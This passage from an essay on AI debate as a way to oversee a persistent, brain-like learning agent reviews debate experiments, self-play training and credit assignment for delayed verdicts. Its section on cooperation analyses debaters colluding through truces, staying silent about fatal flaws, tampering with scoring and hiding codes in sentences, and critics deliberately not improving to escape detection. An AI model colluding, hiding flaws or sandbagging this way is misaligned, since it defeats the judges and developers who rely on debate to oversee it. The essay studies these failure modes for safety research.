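Proposals improved even while the judge was rejecting many good ones, because the proposer learns from differences in reward between its attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that correct proposals at first won 90% of their debates and wrong ones 40%, and that after the critics came to dominate, the figures fell to 20% and 5%. The judge now rejects most correct proposals, but being correct still raises the chance of winning by 15 percentage points. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that runs experiments on debate, makes the general point that a judge can train a good proposer without becoming more accurate, provided its verdicts favour better answers on average.

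Three differences might explain why the judge held up at DeepMind and not here, but nobody has varied them one at a time. The Qwen debaters could solve most of their problems from the start, so their critics rarely had a real error to find and could get more reward by inventing one. Their judge was also weaker, and each message could run to several hundred words. Kenton and colleagues emphasise the first difference, since their own problems left the debater plenty to learn as both proposer and critic.

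### Debaters with assigned sides

Earlier teams told each debater which answer to defend. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used questions about short stories, and the judge could read only the passages that debaters quoted. One Llama 3 8B debater defended the correct answer and another defended the most tempting wrong one. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the team had tuned on human verdicts, and its confidence served as the reward.

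Arnesen and colleagues found that training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67% and the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. When they instead trained models to persuade the judge without an opponent, the judge became no more accurate. These models also seem to have learned quirks of that particular judge. The correlation between win rates under the training judge and under a different judge model not used in training was 0.51 for these models, compared with 0.98 for those trained in debates.

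Debate helped the judge mostly by presenting a case for each side, and refutation added little. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read speeches for both sides by debaters who had never seen each other's arguments.

A year earlier, Anthropic had trained debaters from its Claude 2 model on the same kind of question and trained the judge alongside them. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 steps, but training it required the correct answers, and stronger debaters did not clearly make it more accurate.

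Both experiments assigned the model an answer to defend, so it could learn to argue better but got no practice at choosing the right answer. DeepMind's proposer chose its own answer, which makes that experiment the better guide to an agent that forms its own opinions.

### Prover-estimator debate

Capital letters are an easy trick to spot. A subtler debater could build an argument with so many steps that the critic is sure it contains an error but cannot find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and prover-estimator debate is a proposed solution.

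In this version, a prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives a probability that each one is true. The prover then picks the smaller claim it thinks the estimator is most wrong about and breaks that one down in turn, until they reach a claim simple enough to check directly. The estimator only has to be suitably unsure about the steps; it doesn't have to find the hidden error. Under certain conditions, the theory guarantees that an honest prover comes out ahead and a dishonest one does not.

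In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both the prover and the estimator, starting from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. The questions were again about long stories. Larger commercial models checked the claims and supplied the labels. Those checks determined the prover's reward, and the estimator learned to match the labels through supervised learning.

Training barely changed the prover's behaviour, and its average reward stayed negative or close to zero. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, the smaller claims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 0.5. That is a safe guess under its scoring rule, which penalizes the squared distance from the truth. A guess of 0.5 always receives a penalty of 0.25, while a guess of 0.9 on a false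 claim receives a penalty of 0.81.

Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives don't match what models can learn through gradient-based training (the gradual adjustment of weights that all these experiments use), and that the failure is structural, not merely a matter of scale. Their evidence is too thin to support this conclusion. They describe agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with how little the prover changed. The schedule allowed the prover only about 20 updates in 100 rounds of training, and the debates were too shallow to contain the long, tangled arguments the method is meant to handle. Runs with 3 and 8 billion parameters went no better, but the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. Models this small struggle even to break a claim into sensible parts, so their failure is weak evidence about what a capable model would learn.

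The experiment bears on one design for a brain-like agent. The estimator is the closest thing anyone has tested to a Thought Assessor that learns from debate, because it scores each step of an argument and adjusts the score to match a label. Here the labels were noisy, the steps often made little sense, and the scores never settled. An assessor that had to score half-formed thoughts could have the same problem, even in a much larger system.

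### When a critic helps a weak judge

Two other teams studied what a critic contributes without changing the models' weights. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a stronger model answer programming problems and logic puzzles. A weaker judge then labelled each answer correct or incorrect after hearing either the proposer's defence alone or both the proposer and a critic. The critic was free to agree with the proposer.

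The critic helped in three of the five model pairings. The table gives the gain in macro-F1, a score that weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers equally. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did some checking of its own. They come from the team's plainer account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal).

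| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, proposer alone | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

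In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it. This explanation is plausible, but five pairings are too few to confirm it. The first three pairings are also the most capable, so general ability could account for the pattern. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing also fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt.

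In one case where the critic helped, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to s. It rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a case where the program would fail. The judge could confirm the error with a case like n = 3 and s = 3, where the minimum is 5. In a failure from the gpt-oss pairing, the critic correctly said that a program broke when n was 0, but the judge wrongly replied that the code treated 0 as a special case.

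In the three successful pairings, the critic cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the rate of unfair rejections about the same. The trained critics in the Qwen mathematics experiment, however, made unfair rejections much more common. Elasky and colleagues' critics got no reward for winning and could agree with a good answer. Rewarding critics for winning seems to cause the unfair rejections, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

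Elasky and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with the DeepMind result. In their pilot debates on mathematics, models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense, so exposing a bad step did not show that the answer was wrong. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. A judge that finds a flaw may still have to work out the answer for itself, which removes some of debate's supposed advantage. Debate might therefore do better on tasks where the reasoning counts, though it might do worse on tasks with no clear right answer, where a persuasive argument is harder to tell from a sound one.

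Arcadia Alignment simulated training by selecting from many samples. For each question, the team generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then picked the ones that did best with the judge. Picking from a larger number optimizes more strongly for the judge's approval. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning turned off. The main results cover 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs.

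On the programming questions, picking the solutions that the judge liked best made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Using the most damaging critiques instead of unselected ones made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy on any of the three tasks, so an untrained critic is good enough by this measure.

In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, frozen critics did no better than having no critic, or did worse, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train along with the proposer. The results probably differ because reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the critic than selection does. Selection can only choose among things the model already says, and it carries nothing over from one question to the next. In reinforcement learning, a proposer can practise against a frozen critic for thousands of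 debates until it learns to beat it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that stronger critics might start to matter once the proposer has learned to fool ordinary ones. A persistent agent would put the critic under even more pressure, so DeepMind's result is probably the better guide to what such an agent would need.

The teams' results also differ on whether replies to the critic help. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, replies changed almost no verdicts. Arcadia Alignment found that they helped with programming and grid puzzles but hurt with formal proofs, and DeepMind found that they helped only the weakened judge. Replies may add little when a judge can check a criticism unaided, but that doesn't explain why they hurt with formal proofs.

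### What a persistent agent would lack

Applying these results to a brain-like agent requires inference. The encouraging result, DeepMind's stable judge, depended on several conditions that such an agent would lack.

The first is a training run that ends. The frozen judge held up for as long as DeepMind trained against it, and by then the win rates between earlier and later versions of the debaters had roughly settled. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will eventually find its flaws unless something prevents it. A critic prevented this for one run, but an agent that learned for years would keep searching for flaws, and a frozen judge would fall further behind it. Updating the judge would again require known answers, which Anthropic's team had in 2023.

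The language models also kept no memory of earlier debates, so a model could develop tricks that worked on the judge only through many small changes to its weights. The tricks still developed quickly. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the model that learned from true answers did much better on familiar problems than on new ones, but the difference in reward was much smaller for the model that learned from the judge. Their explanation is that the judge makes similar mistakes on every question, while a mathematical skill helps only with some. An agent with a lasting memory could notice such a mistake once and plan to exploit it in the next debate.

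The models also could not choose what to work on. The Qwen proposers kept improving even when the judge rejected most of their correct answers, because they had to answer every question and correct answers still earned more reward than wrong ones. A brain-like agent in the same position would also learn that proposing any answer brings little reward. With the invented numbers above, its value estimate for proposing a correct answer would fall from 0.90 to 0.20. If it had other sources of reward, it might stop proposing answers.

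Finally, DeepMind can tolerate a critic that bluffs because it plans to discard everything but the proposer's first answer, so users will never interact with the critic. A persistent agent would keep what it learned from playing the critic in its world model and value estimates, even if the developers discarded the transcript, and could draw on it the next time it had to persuade someone.

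## One agent arguing both sides

Debate needs two opponents, but a brain-like agent is a single agent with a single stream of reward. If its designers simply have it argue both sides of a question, the rewards cancel out. Write r for the proposer's reward, so that the critic gets 1 − r. An agent that plays both roles collects

r + (1 − r) = 1

whatever it argues and whichever side wins. If its value estimate starts below 1, every debate goes better than expected and strengthens good and bad arguments alike. Once the estimate reaches 1, the reward prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0, and the verdict teaches the agent nothing about how to argue.

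The same thing happens in the middle of a debate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent finds a laboratory report that raises the proposer's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. The critic's chance falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so the total is still 1 and the agent has no reason to look for more reports like it. If the effort of arguing reduces its reward at all, the agent does best by saying as little as possible.

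Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for GRPO in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*. GRPO is a common training method that scores a group of replies and strengthens those that beat the group's average. Suppose each reply counts as a move by both players in a zero-sum game, and two replies earn 0.6 and −0.2 for the first player. They earn −0.6 and 0.2 for the second, so the group's average is exactly zero. Training then strengthens each reply as one player's move and weakens it equally as the other's. These changes always cancel exactly, so more data doesn't help. The proof doesn't cover separate copies of a model, or roles that have separate averages.

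Nie and colleagues avoid the problem by having the model write a strategy for each player and rewarding it when neither player could gain much by switching strategies. A computer can check this for a small table of payoffs, but checking it for a debate would require knowing the best possible argument on each side.

### How language models play both roles

Developers train single language models to play both sides, and the models learn. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one model played noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against itself, with a prompt specifying which player it was. The training program kept a running average of past rewards, or baseline, for each role in each game, and reinforced a player's moves only if their reward exceeded the baseline for that role. Without separate baselines, the models stopped reasoning after about 200 training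 steps and increasingly left the space for their thoughts empty.

Suppose the critic wins 70% of debates. A single baseline for both roles would be 0.5, so an average critic would score 0.2 above it and an average proposer 0.2 below, though neither had argued better or worse than usual. With separate baselines of 0.7 for the critic and 0.3 for the proposer, both differences are zero. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes the single baseline as biasing the learning. In standard theory, however, a fixed baseline adds noise but doesn't bias the average update, and Liu and colleagues likewise present separate baselines as a way to reduce noise. The error would be more serious for a brain-like agent, because its value estimates also determine which thoughts it keeps.

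As a shortcut, *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) treats every position as worth zero, because two equally skilled players should come out even. This would work badly for debate. A debater that has just contradicted itself has fallen behind, and when debates had no word limit, Google DeepMind's critics won almost all of them, even though they shared all their weights with the proposers.

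Kenton and colleagues separate the roles differently. Their program picks one turn of the debate at random, generates the earlier turns once, and samples several replies at the chosen turn. It plays each reply out to a verdict, but updates the weights using only the replies at the chosen turn. When that turn is a critique, the update therefore uses several critiques of the same solution and doesn't use the proposer's reward. Each debater's reasoning is also private, so the critic sees the solution but not any doubts in the proposer's reasoning. Even so, the team had to cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep two-player training stable.

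### When the agent remembers the other side

A persistent agent can't separate the roles so cleanly, even if it is told which one it is playing, because its value estimate predicts all future reward. While arguing as the proposer, it would still expect to receive the critic's share as well, and the two shares would still add up to 1.

The designers could instead give the agent two verdict components, like Byrnes's separate value estimates, and count only one at a time. When the agent argues as the proposer, finding the laboratory report raises the proposer's component from 0.5 to 0.8. When it argues as the critic, only the critic's component counts. This should restore the learning signal, although nobody has tried it on an agent that keeps learning.

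Memory could improve the criticism. If an agent had low confidence in the fourth step of its argument, it could use that information to attack the step as critic. Irving and colleagues suggested a similar approach for neural networks, letting each debater read the other's earlier internal activity. They expected this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. As a safeguard, training would treat the earlier activity as fixed, so that no debater learned to change its own activity to mislead its opponent.

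It is hard to see how to build the same safeguard into a brain-like agent, whose learning rule strengthens any thought that leads to reward. As proposer, the agent gains if it later does badly as critic. It could therefore learn not to dwell on the weak fourth step, so that it has no doubts about that step to remember as critic. A language model's private reasoning doesn't help the critic in this way, because the critic never sees it.

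### Copies and separate agents

The designers could avoid the cancellation by using two agents, each with its own reward. The second agent could be a copy of the first or an agent with a different history. We can only infer how these options compare over a long period of learning.

When one agent plays both roles, the proposer and critic always have the same knowledge. They may not stay equally skilled, because the critic moves second and because, as Kenton and colleagues note, two roles that share weights may interfere with each other's learning. Irving and colleagues suggest borrowing a handicap from Go, where the second player gets 6.5 extra points. In debate, the handicap would have to change who wins, since adding a bonus to every proposer's reward wouldn't change which argument earns the most. For example, if good answers typically left the judge only 40% confident after a skilled attack,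 the designers could let the proposer win whenever the judge's confidence was above 40%.

The drawback of a single agent is that it has the same blind spots on both sides. Suppose it overlooks 20% of the flaws in its own arguments. As critic, it will overlook the same 20%, however many debates it holds. If a second agent also overlooked 20%, but independently of the first, only 4% of the flaws (0.2 × 0.2) would escape both. Real pairs of agents would fall somewhere between 4% and 20%.

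Two fresh copies have the same skill and blind spots as a single agent, but they diverge as soon as they learn from different rewards. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) notes that play between identical copies is guaranteed to find the best strategies in certain two-player zero-sum games, given enough capacity and computation. That guarantee offers little assurance once the copies differ. The losing copy may close a small gap because it has more to gain from improving, but it may not close a large one, since a copy that loses every debate gets the same reward for its good arguments as for its bad ones.

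The designers could restore the balance by replacing the weaker copy with a new copy of the stronger one. But this would give both copies the same blind spots again and lose anything only the weaker copy had learned. A less drastic option is to keep a pool of older copies as occasional opponents, which could also stop the debaters from forgetting how to answer lies. Irving and colleagues point out that the first version of AlphaGo used such a pool and later versions didn't, and that a pool doesn't guarantee stability. For a brain-like agent, the designers would have to switch off learning in the stored copies or reload them before each debate.

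Engineers would also need a way to notice an imbalance between the two sides. The win rate between two current debaters can stay flat while both are changing, so Kenton and colleagues matched each debater against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer improved for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%. Engineers could run the same test on stored copies of a persistent agent.

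Agents with separate histories are the most likely to catch each other's mistakes. In the dispute over the cracked bridge, an agent that had spent years on corrosion would notice different errors from one that had spent years on traffic loads. But nothing keeps them evenly matched, and Irving and colleagues warn that a debater who is too strong may be able to tell lies that the other cannot refute. The agents may also come to miss the same flaws, because each hears the other's arguments and neither gets any reward for raising a kind of flaw that their judge doesn't recognize.

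A reasonable compromise would be to make two copies of the agent from one snapshot and give them different work between debates. They would start out evenly matched and gradually learn different things, though the designers would have to keep checking that neither had become stronger than the other.

### Whether the debaters could cooperate

Two persistent debaters may meet thousands of times and remember every meeting. In many games, this lets both players gain by cooperating, but not in an exactly constant-sum game. Suppose the proposer can secure an average of 0.6 per debate by playing its best and the critic can secure 0.4. These add up to 1, the whole reward, so no bargain can give both of them more. However they behave, they share exactly 100 units of reward over a hundred debates. This is why Irving and colleagues concluded that memory of past debates leaves optimal play unchanged.

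The conclusion assumes that both debaters value later rewards equally and agree about how likely each outcome is. A patient debater could let an impatient one win today in return for two wins next month, and both would count this as a gain. Two debaters who disagree about how the judge will react to a tactic can both expect to gain from trying it. Fresh copies of an agent would rarely differ in these ways, but agents with separate histories might often differ.

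Incentives outside the verdict are a bigger problem. Suppose that the effort of arguing in earnest lowers each side's reward by 0.05, and a token effort lowers it by 0.01. Two evenly matched debaters get 0.45 each if both argue in earnest and 0.49 each if they keep a truce in which both make a token effort. If one of them breaks the truce, it wins 90% of the time and gets 0.85, which is 0.36 more than under the truce. If the other responds by arguing in earnest from then on, the first gets 0.04 less in every later debate than it would have under the truce. The truce holds if those later losses add up to more than 0.36, which requires each debate to count for more than 0.9 times as much as the one before.

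The language-model experiments have penalties like these too. Kenton and colleagues penalize long critiques and impose a penalty of −1 for a badly formatted reply, so the two rewards don't always add up to 1. Their models had no memory of earlier debates, so they couldn't exploit this by keeping a bargain from one debate to the next.

Well-meant changes to the rules can have the same effect. Suppose a critic has a 40% chance of winning if it keeps quiet about a subtle flaw. If it mentions the flaw, the judge has a 20% chance of getting confused, and otherwise the critic wins 48% of the time. If a confused judge splits the reward evenly, the critic's expected reward for speaking up is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.48, or about 0.48. If the designers discourage confusion by giving both sides nothing, that falls to 0.38, and the critic does better by staying silent. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding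 both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea because nobody can define honesty in advance, so the debaters could collude on mutually consistent lies.

A shared interest in later work may be the most serious problem for persistent agents, because it doesn't require a bargain. Suppose the judge is about to approve a project that would bring both debaters later reward. The critic could expose a fatal flaw in the plan, but this would raise its expected verdict by 0.3 and reduce its later reward by 0.4. It would therefore keep quiet, even if it never debated the proposer again. In the extreme case, which Irving and colleagues also raise, a debater tampers with the scoring so that both sides win every time. Their combined score is then 2, and neither has a selfish reason to report the tampering.

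The argument that persistent debaters will come to an arrangement has four premises:

1. Some way of going easy on each other gives them more reward in total than an all-out contest does.
2. They expect to meet again, and later rewards count for enough to outweigh a single betrayal.
3. Each can tell whether the other is keeping to the arrangement.
4. Learning or planning leads them to the arrangement in the first place.

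If all four hold, the judge loses the criticism that debate is supposed to provide. This argument is theoretical, and nobody has tested it on persistent debaters.

The first premise is hard to avoid for any agent that has rewards besides the verdict. The designers have more control over the second. If an agent discounts reward by a factor of 0.999 every second, a debate an hour away counts for less than 3% of its full value, so no truce would last. But the same agent would be useless for long projects. The third premise seems easy to satisfy, since both debaters can see the arguments, and copies can also predict each other. They might develop signals that the judge doesn't notice. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* cites earlier self-play experiments in which models drifted away from language that people could understand, even when they started with it. A debater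 still has to persuade its judge, which limits the drift but doesn't rule out a code hidden in ordinary sentences.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. In a note to their blog post, Kenton and colleagues accept that systems which are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool a judge. They reply that debate training starts with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude, and tries to prevent collusion locally. With the numbers above, a debater's reward falls from 0.45 to 0.09 if it goes easy on an opponent that is still trying to win. A system that learns in small steps would therefore lose reward with each step towards a truce, unless its opponent happened to take the same step. An honest start could also protect a brain-like agent because, if it already disliked misleading the judge, it would evaluate a truce by its current values and reject it.

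This reply is convincing for language models in short training runs, but weaker for a persistent agent. An agent that plans with a world model can think of a truce without first trying the unrewarded steps that lead to it, and a copy can guess that its twin has had the same idea. The reply also doesn't cover a critic with a stake in the project, which gains from silence immediately. Each reward for silence slightly strengthens the thoughts that led to it, so an agent that began honest would stay honest only if its dislike of misleading the judge withstood years of small rewards for doing so.

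Designers would therefore want to detect debaters that hold back. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before trusting a debate-trained system that keeps training during deployment. One requirement is evidence that the debaters aren't avoiding strategies that would earn them more reward. They admit that nobody yet knows how to get such evidence reliably, but one of their suggestions is to keep one debater fixed and train the other further against it. If the fixed debater's reward barely falls, that debater probably wasn't holding back.

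Engineers could adapt this test by copying both agents, switching off learning in the proposer, and rewarding the critic based only on verdicts. If the critic soon started winning far more often, the two agents had probably been holding back against each other. But a critic that understood the test could hide this by deliberately not improving.

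## Learning from a rare and late verdict

Debate verdicts are both rare and late, and these are separate problems. An agent that held one debate a month and heard the verdict immediately would have little evidence, but it would know which argument the evidence was about. Delay would be a problem even if verdicts were plentiful, because an agent that held thousands of debates a day and got all the verdicts a week later would struggle to connect each verdict with the thoughts behind it. A better way to connect them wouldn't make up for a shortage of verdicts.

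The calculations below follow from statistics and standard learning rules, and the numbers in their examples are invented. The measurements come from animals and from artificial agents that stop learning when training ends.

### How much a verdict can teach

A win-or-loss verdict carries at most one bit of information, the same as the toss of a fair coin. If the agent wins a fraction p of its debates, the average information in a verdict is

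H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A win-or-lose verdict carries an average of 1 bit when the agent's probability of winning, p, is 0.5, 0.47 bits when p is 0.9 and 0.08 bits when p is 0.99, so an agent that nearly always wins learns little from one more debate. In a debate of 100 thoughts, even a full bit is only 0.01 bits per thought. A graded verdict can carry more. Kenton and colleagues average eight votes from the judge, which allows nine possible scores and at most 3.2 bits. But all eight votes are about the same debate, so averaging them reduces noise from the judge's inconsistency but not from which arguments the debaters happened to think of.

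Suppose an agent sometimes opens with its strongest evidence and sometimes saves it for later. It wins 52% of debates the first way and 50% the second way. The number of debates of each kind that it would take to detect the difference is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.52 × 0.48 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.52 − 0.50)² ≈ 9,800

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The agent would therefore need about 19,600 debates in total, or more than five years at ten debates a day. Larger effects require far fewer debates. If the better opening won 60% of debates, about 385 of each kind would be enough.

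A learning algorithm makes a small adjustment after every verdict without testing for statistical significance, and the adjustments are as noisy as the verdicts. After 400 debates with each opening, there is still a 29% chance that the worse opening has the better record. An agent that switched to that opening would stop collecting the evidence that could correct the mistake.

The agent can at least use the same 19,600 debates to test many habits at once, such as its openings, its use of numbers and its tone, provided that it varies them independently. However, if it tested 1,000 habits that made no difference, about 25 of them would pass the 5% test as helpful by luck, and an agent that kept testing could accumulate many useless habits this way.

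Less noisy verdicts would help more. Suppose the judge reported a confidence with a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for wins and losses, and the better opening raised average confidence by the same two points. The agent would need only about 390 debates with each opening.

### How reward moves back through a debate

To isolate the problem of delay, suppose that every debate consists of the same 100 thoughts and that the agent always wins. All the value estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and γ is 1, so later rewards count in full.

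In the first debate, the agent expects no reward and gets none until the verdict, so the first 99 reward prediction errors are 0. The last one is 1, which raises the value estimate of thought 100 to 0.1. In the second debate, the estimate increases from 0 at thought 99 to 0.1 at thought 100, so the estimate for thought 99 rises to 0.01. Each further debate extends the reward's effect back by one thought, so it reaches the first thought in the hundredth debate.

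Suppose a debate is a chain of 100 thoughts, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent updates its estimate of each thought's value using only the estimate for the next thought. The verdict then takes 100 debates to affect the first thought's estimate, which at that point is only 0.1^100. The estimate reaches half its proper value after about 1,000 debates, which is the length of the chain divided by the learning rate. A learning rate of 1 would cut this to 100 debates, but each new verdict would erase what the agent had learned from earlier ones. Real debates are harder because the agent rarely has exactly the same thought twice, so it has to recognize which thoughts are of the same kind.

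Eligibility traces speed this up. A trace is a temporary mark on a recent thought that determines how much credit the thought gets for what happens next. When a thought occurs, its trace goes up by 1. At each later step, the trace shrinks by a factor of γλ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Each prediction error then changes the value of every marked thought at once:

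V(thought) ← V(thought) + α × δ × trace

A thought k steps before the verdict gets (γλ)ᵏ times as much credit as the last one. When λ is 0, this is the one-step method.

| γλ | Credit 10 thoughts back | 100 thoughts back | 1,000 thoughts back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | practically none |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Suppose the verdict is 0.4 better than the agent expected. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the last thought rises by 0.04. The estimate for the hundredth thought back rises by 0.015 if γλ is 0.99, but by only 0.0002 if it is 0.95.

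Longer traces give credit to thoughts that contributed nothing. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a baby who grabs a bottle of milk successfully on the third try. A trace much shorter than a second gives the successful movement no credit, while one much longer than a second gives the two failed movements nearly as much credit as the successful one.

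A debate has the same problem on a larger scale. An agent with two thoughts a second has 7,200 in an hour. For the first to keep 37% of the credit, γλ would have to be about 0.99986, and the agent would then reward everything it had thought in that hour almost equally. The irrelevant thoughts would average out over many debates, but verdicts are already scarce. Traces also don't identify which of several simultaneous thoughts deserves the credit.

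### What brains do about delay

The best-known evidence that brains use something like the prediction-error formula comes from Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues' recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* summarizes these recordings and similar ones in rodents. The neurons responded to unexpected rewards such as a sip of juice. When a sound or light repeatedly came before the juice, the response to the juice shrank and a response to the signal grew. Temporal-difference learning (the method that uses the formula) predicts this, because the error is positive when a signal raises the expected reward and zero when a reward is fully expected.

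There is also direct evidence for eligibility traces. In the theory that Gerstner and colleagues review, two connected neurons that are active together leave a temporary flag at the synapse between them. The synapse changes only if a further signal, such as dopamine, arrives before the flag fades. Yagishita and colleagues (2014) tested this on single synapses in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region that receives reward-related dopamine signals. They imitated an incoming signal by releasing glutamate onto the synapse, then immediately made the receiving neuron fire three times. They repeated this ten times in one second and triggered a burst of dopamine at various delays. After 15 rounds, they measured whether the synapse had grown.

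It grew if the dopamine came during the pairing or up to a second after the pairing ended. Dopamine had no effect if it came before the pairing began or four seconds after it ended. *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020), by members of the same group, describes the window as only a few seconds long.

Other parts of the brain have longer windows. Gerstner and colleagues report that synapses in the cortex could still strengthen when a drug that acts like noradrenaline came five seconds after the activity, but not ten. In the hippocampus, which is important for memory, dopamine could still strengthen synapses after a minute, but not after half an hour. Most verdicts take much longer than a minute to arrive.

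The short window in the accumbens also appears in behaviour. Yamaguchi, Maeda and colleagues (2022), in *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens*, played mice a half-second tone and gave them water at different times. After 180 pairings, the mice licked in response to the tone if the water had come within a second of it, but not if the interval had been two seconds. The team found the same limit when it stimulated the inputs to the accumbens directly instead of playing the tone. But the experiment lasted only one session, and in other experiments, mice have learned over several days to expect sugar three seconds after a tone. The limit therefore seems to apply to one fast kind of learning, and animals have other ways to bridge a longer gap.

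Short traces can also be enough to identify the right cause among many distractions. In a 2007 simulation of 1,000 neurons, Eugene Izhikevich picked one synapse and, whenever its two neurons fired in quick succession, released simulated dopamine one to three seconds later. The other neurons kept firing during the delay, so many synapses had fresh traces when the dopamine arrived. The chosen synapse still became much stronger, because the others coincided with dopamine only by chance. However, the method needs many repetitions and a trace that lasts until the dopamine arrives.

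Replay could let a short trace cover distant events. Foster and Wilson (2006) recorded neurons in the hippocampus, each representing a place, in rats that ran along a track to get food. When the rats stopped at the end, these neurons replayed the run in reverse order in a fraction of a second. Replay this fast would fit the whole run into the window for dopamine, but the recordings alone don't prove that the brain uses replay to assign credit.

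An artificial agent could replay a finished debate repeatedly from end to beginning. Going backward doesn't help much by itself at a low learning rate. In the example with 100 thoughts, the first thought would need about 900 backward passes to reach half its proper value, compared with 1,000 forward ones. Replaying helps mainly because it takes little compute, so the agent could make 900 passes overnight. But it would be learning from the same verdict each time, and if the win had been a fluke, it would become very confident in a misleading result.

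Evolution also shortens the delay by adding earlier rewards. An Asterisk essay on Byrnes's theory points out that an animal whose first reward came from surviving or reproducing would get it far too late to learn from it. Instead, animals find food, warmth, play and company rewarding in themselves. The designers of a debating agent could reward it for finding a relevant document or correcting a false statement. But they would then have to define those things well enough to reward them, and a verdict was attractive because it avoided that difficulty.

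### Learning backwards from the reward

So far, the agent learns to predict what comes next and corrects the prediction when it is wrong. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that animals learn in the other direction. When something important happens, they look back through memory for whatever came before it more often than chance would explain. They then use Bayes' rule to turn this into a prediction:

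P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

For a debating agent, the cue could be a type of argument. Suppose the agent cites laboratory reports in 40% of its debates, wins half of all its debates, and cited a report in 48% of the debates it won. Its chance of winning when it cites a report is 0.48 × 0.5 / 0.4, or 60%. The agent doesn't have to pass credit through the thoughts between the citation and the verdict, so the length of the delay doesn't matter as long as the agent remembers citing the report. It still can't tell from this calculation whether the report caused the win, since it might cite reports mainly when it has a strong case.

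Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine in mice under conditions where the two theories predict different things. In one test, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response to the sugar grew in every mouse. If dopamine signals prediction error, the response should have been strongest at first and then declined slightly as the mice came to expect sugar there. The team also moved the sugar from three seconds after a tone to nine. The mice adjusted the timing of their licking, but their dopamine response to the tone hardly changed, although a later reward should have made the tone less valuable. When the sugar stopped coming, the response to the tone lasted well after the mice had stopped licking.

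These results are hard to fit into the standard theory, but the dispute is still open. Qian and colleagues weakened the link between a cue and a reward by giving mice extra rewards. The link weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when a different cue came before them, and Qian and colleagues took this as evidence that animals learn forwards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the mice may have treated the two cues as equivalent, in which case an extra reward that followed the different cue would still have been evidence that cues come before rewards. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (Balsam, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) offers another account, in which learning depends on how much a cue narrows down when the reward will come.

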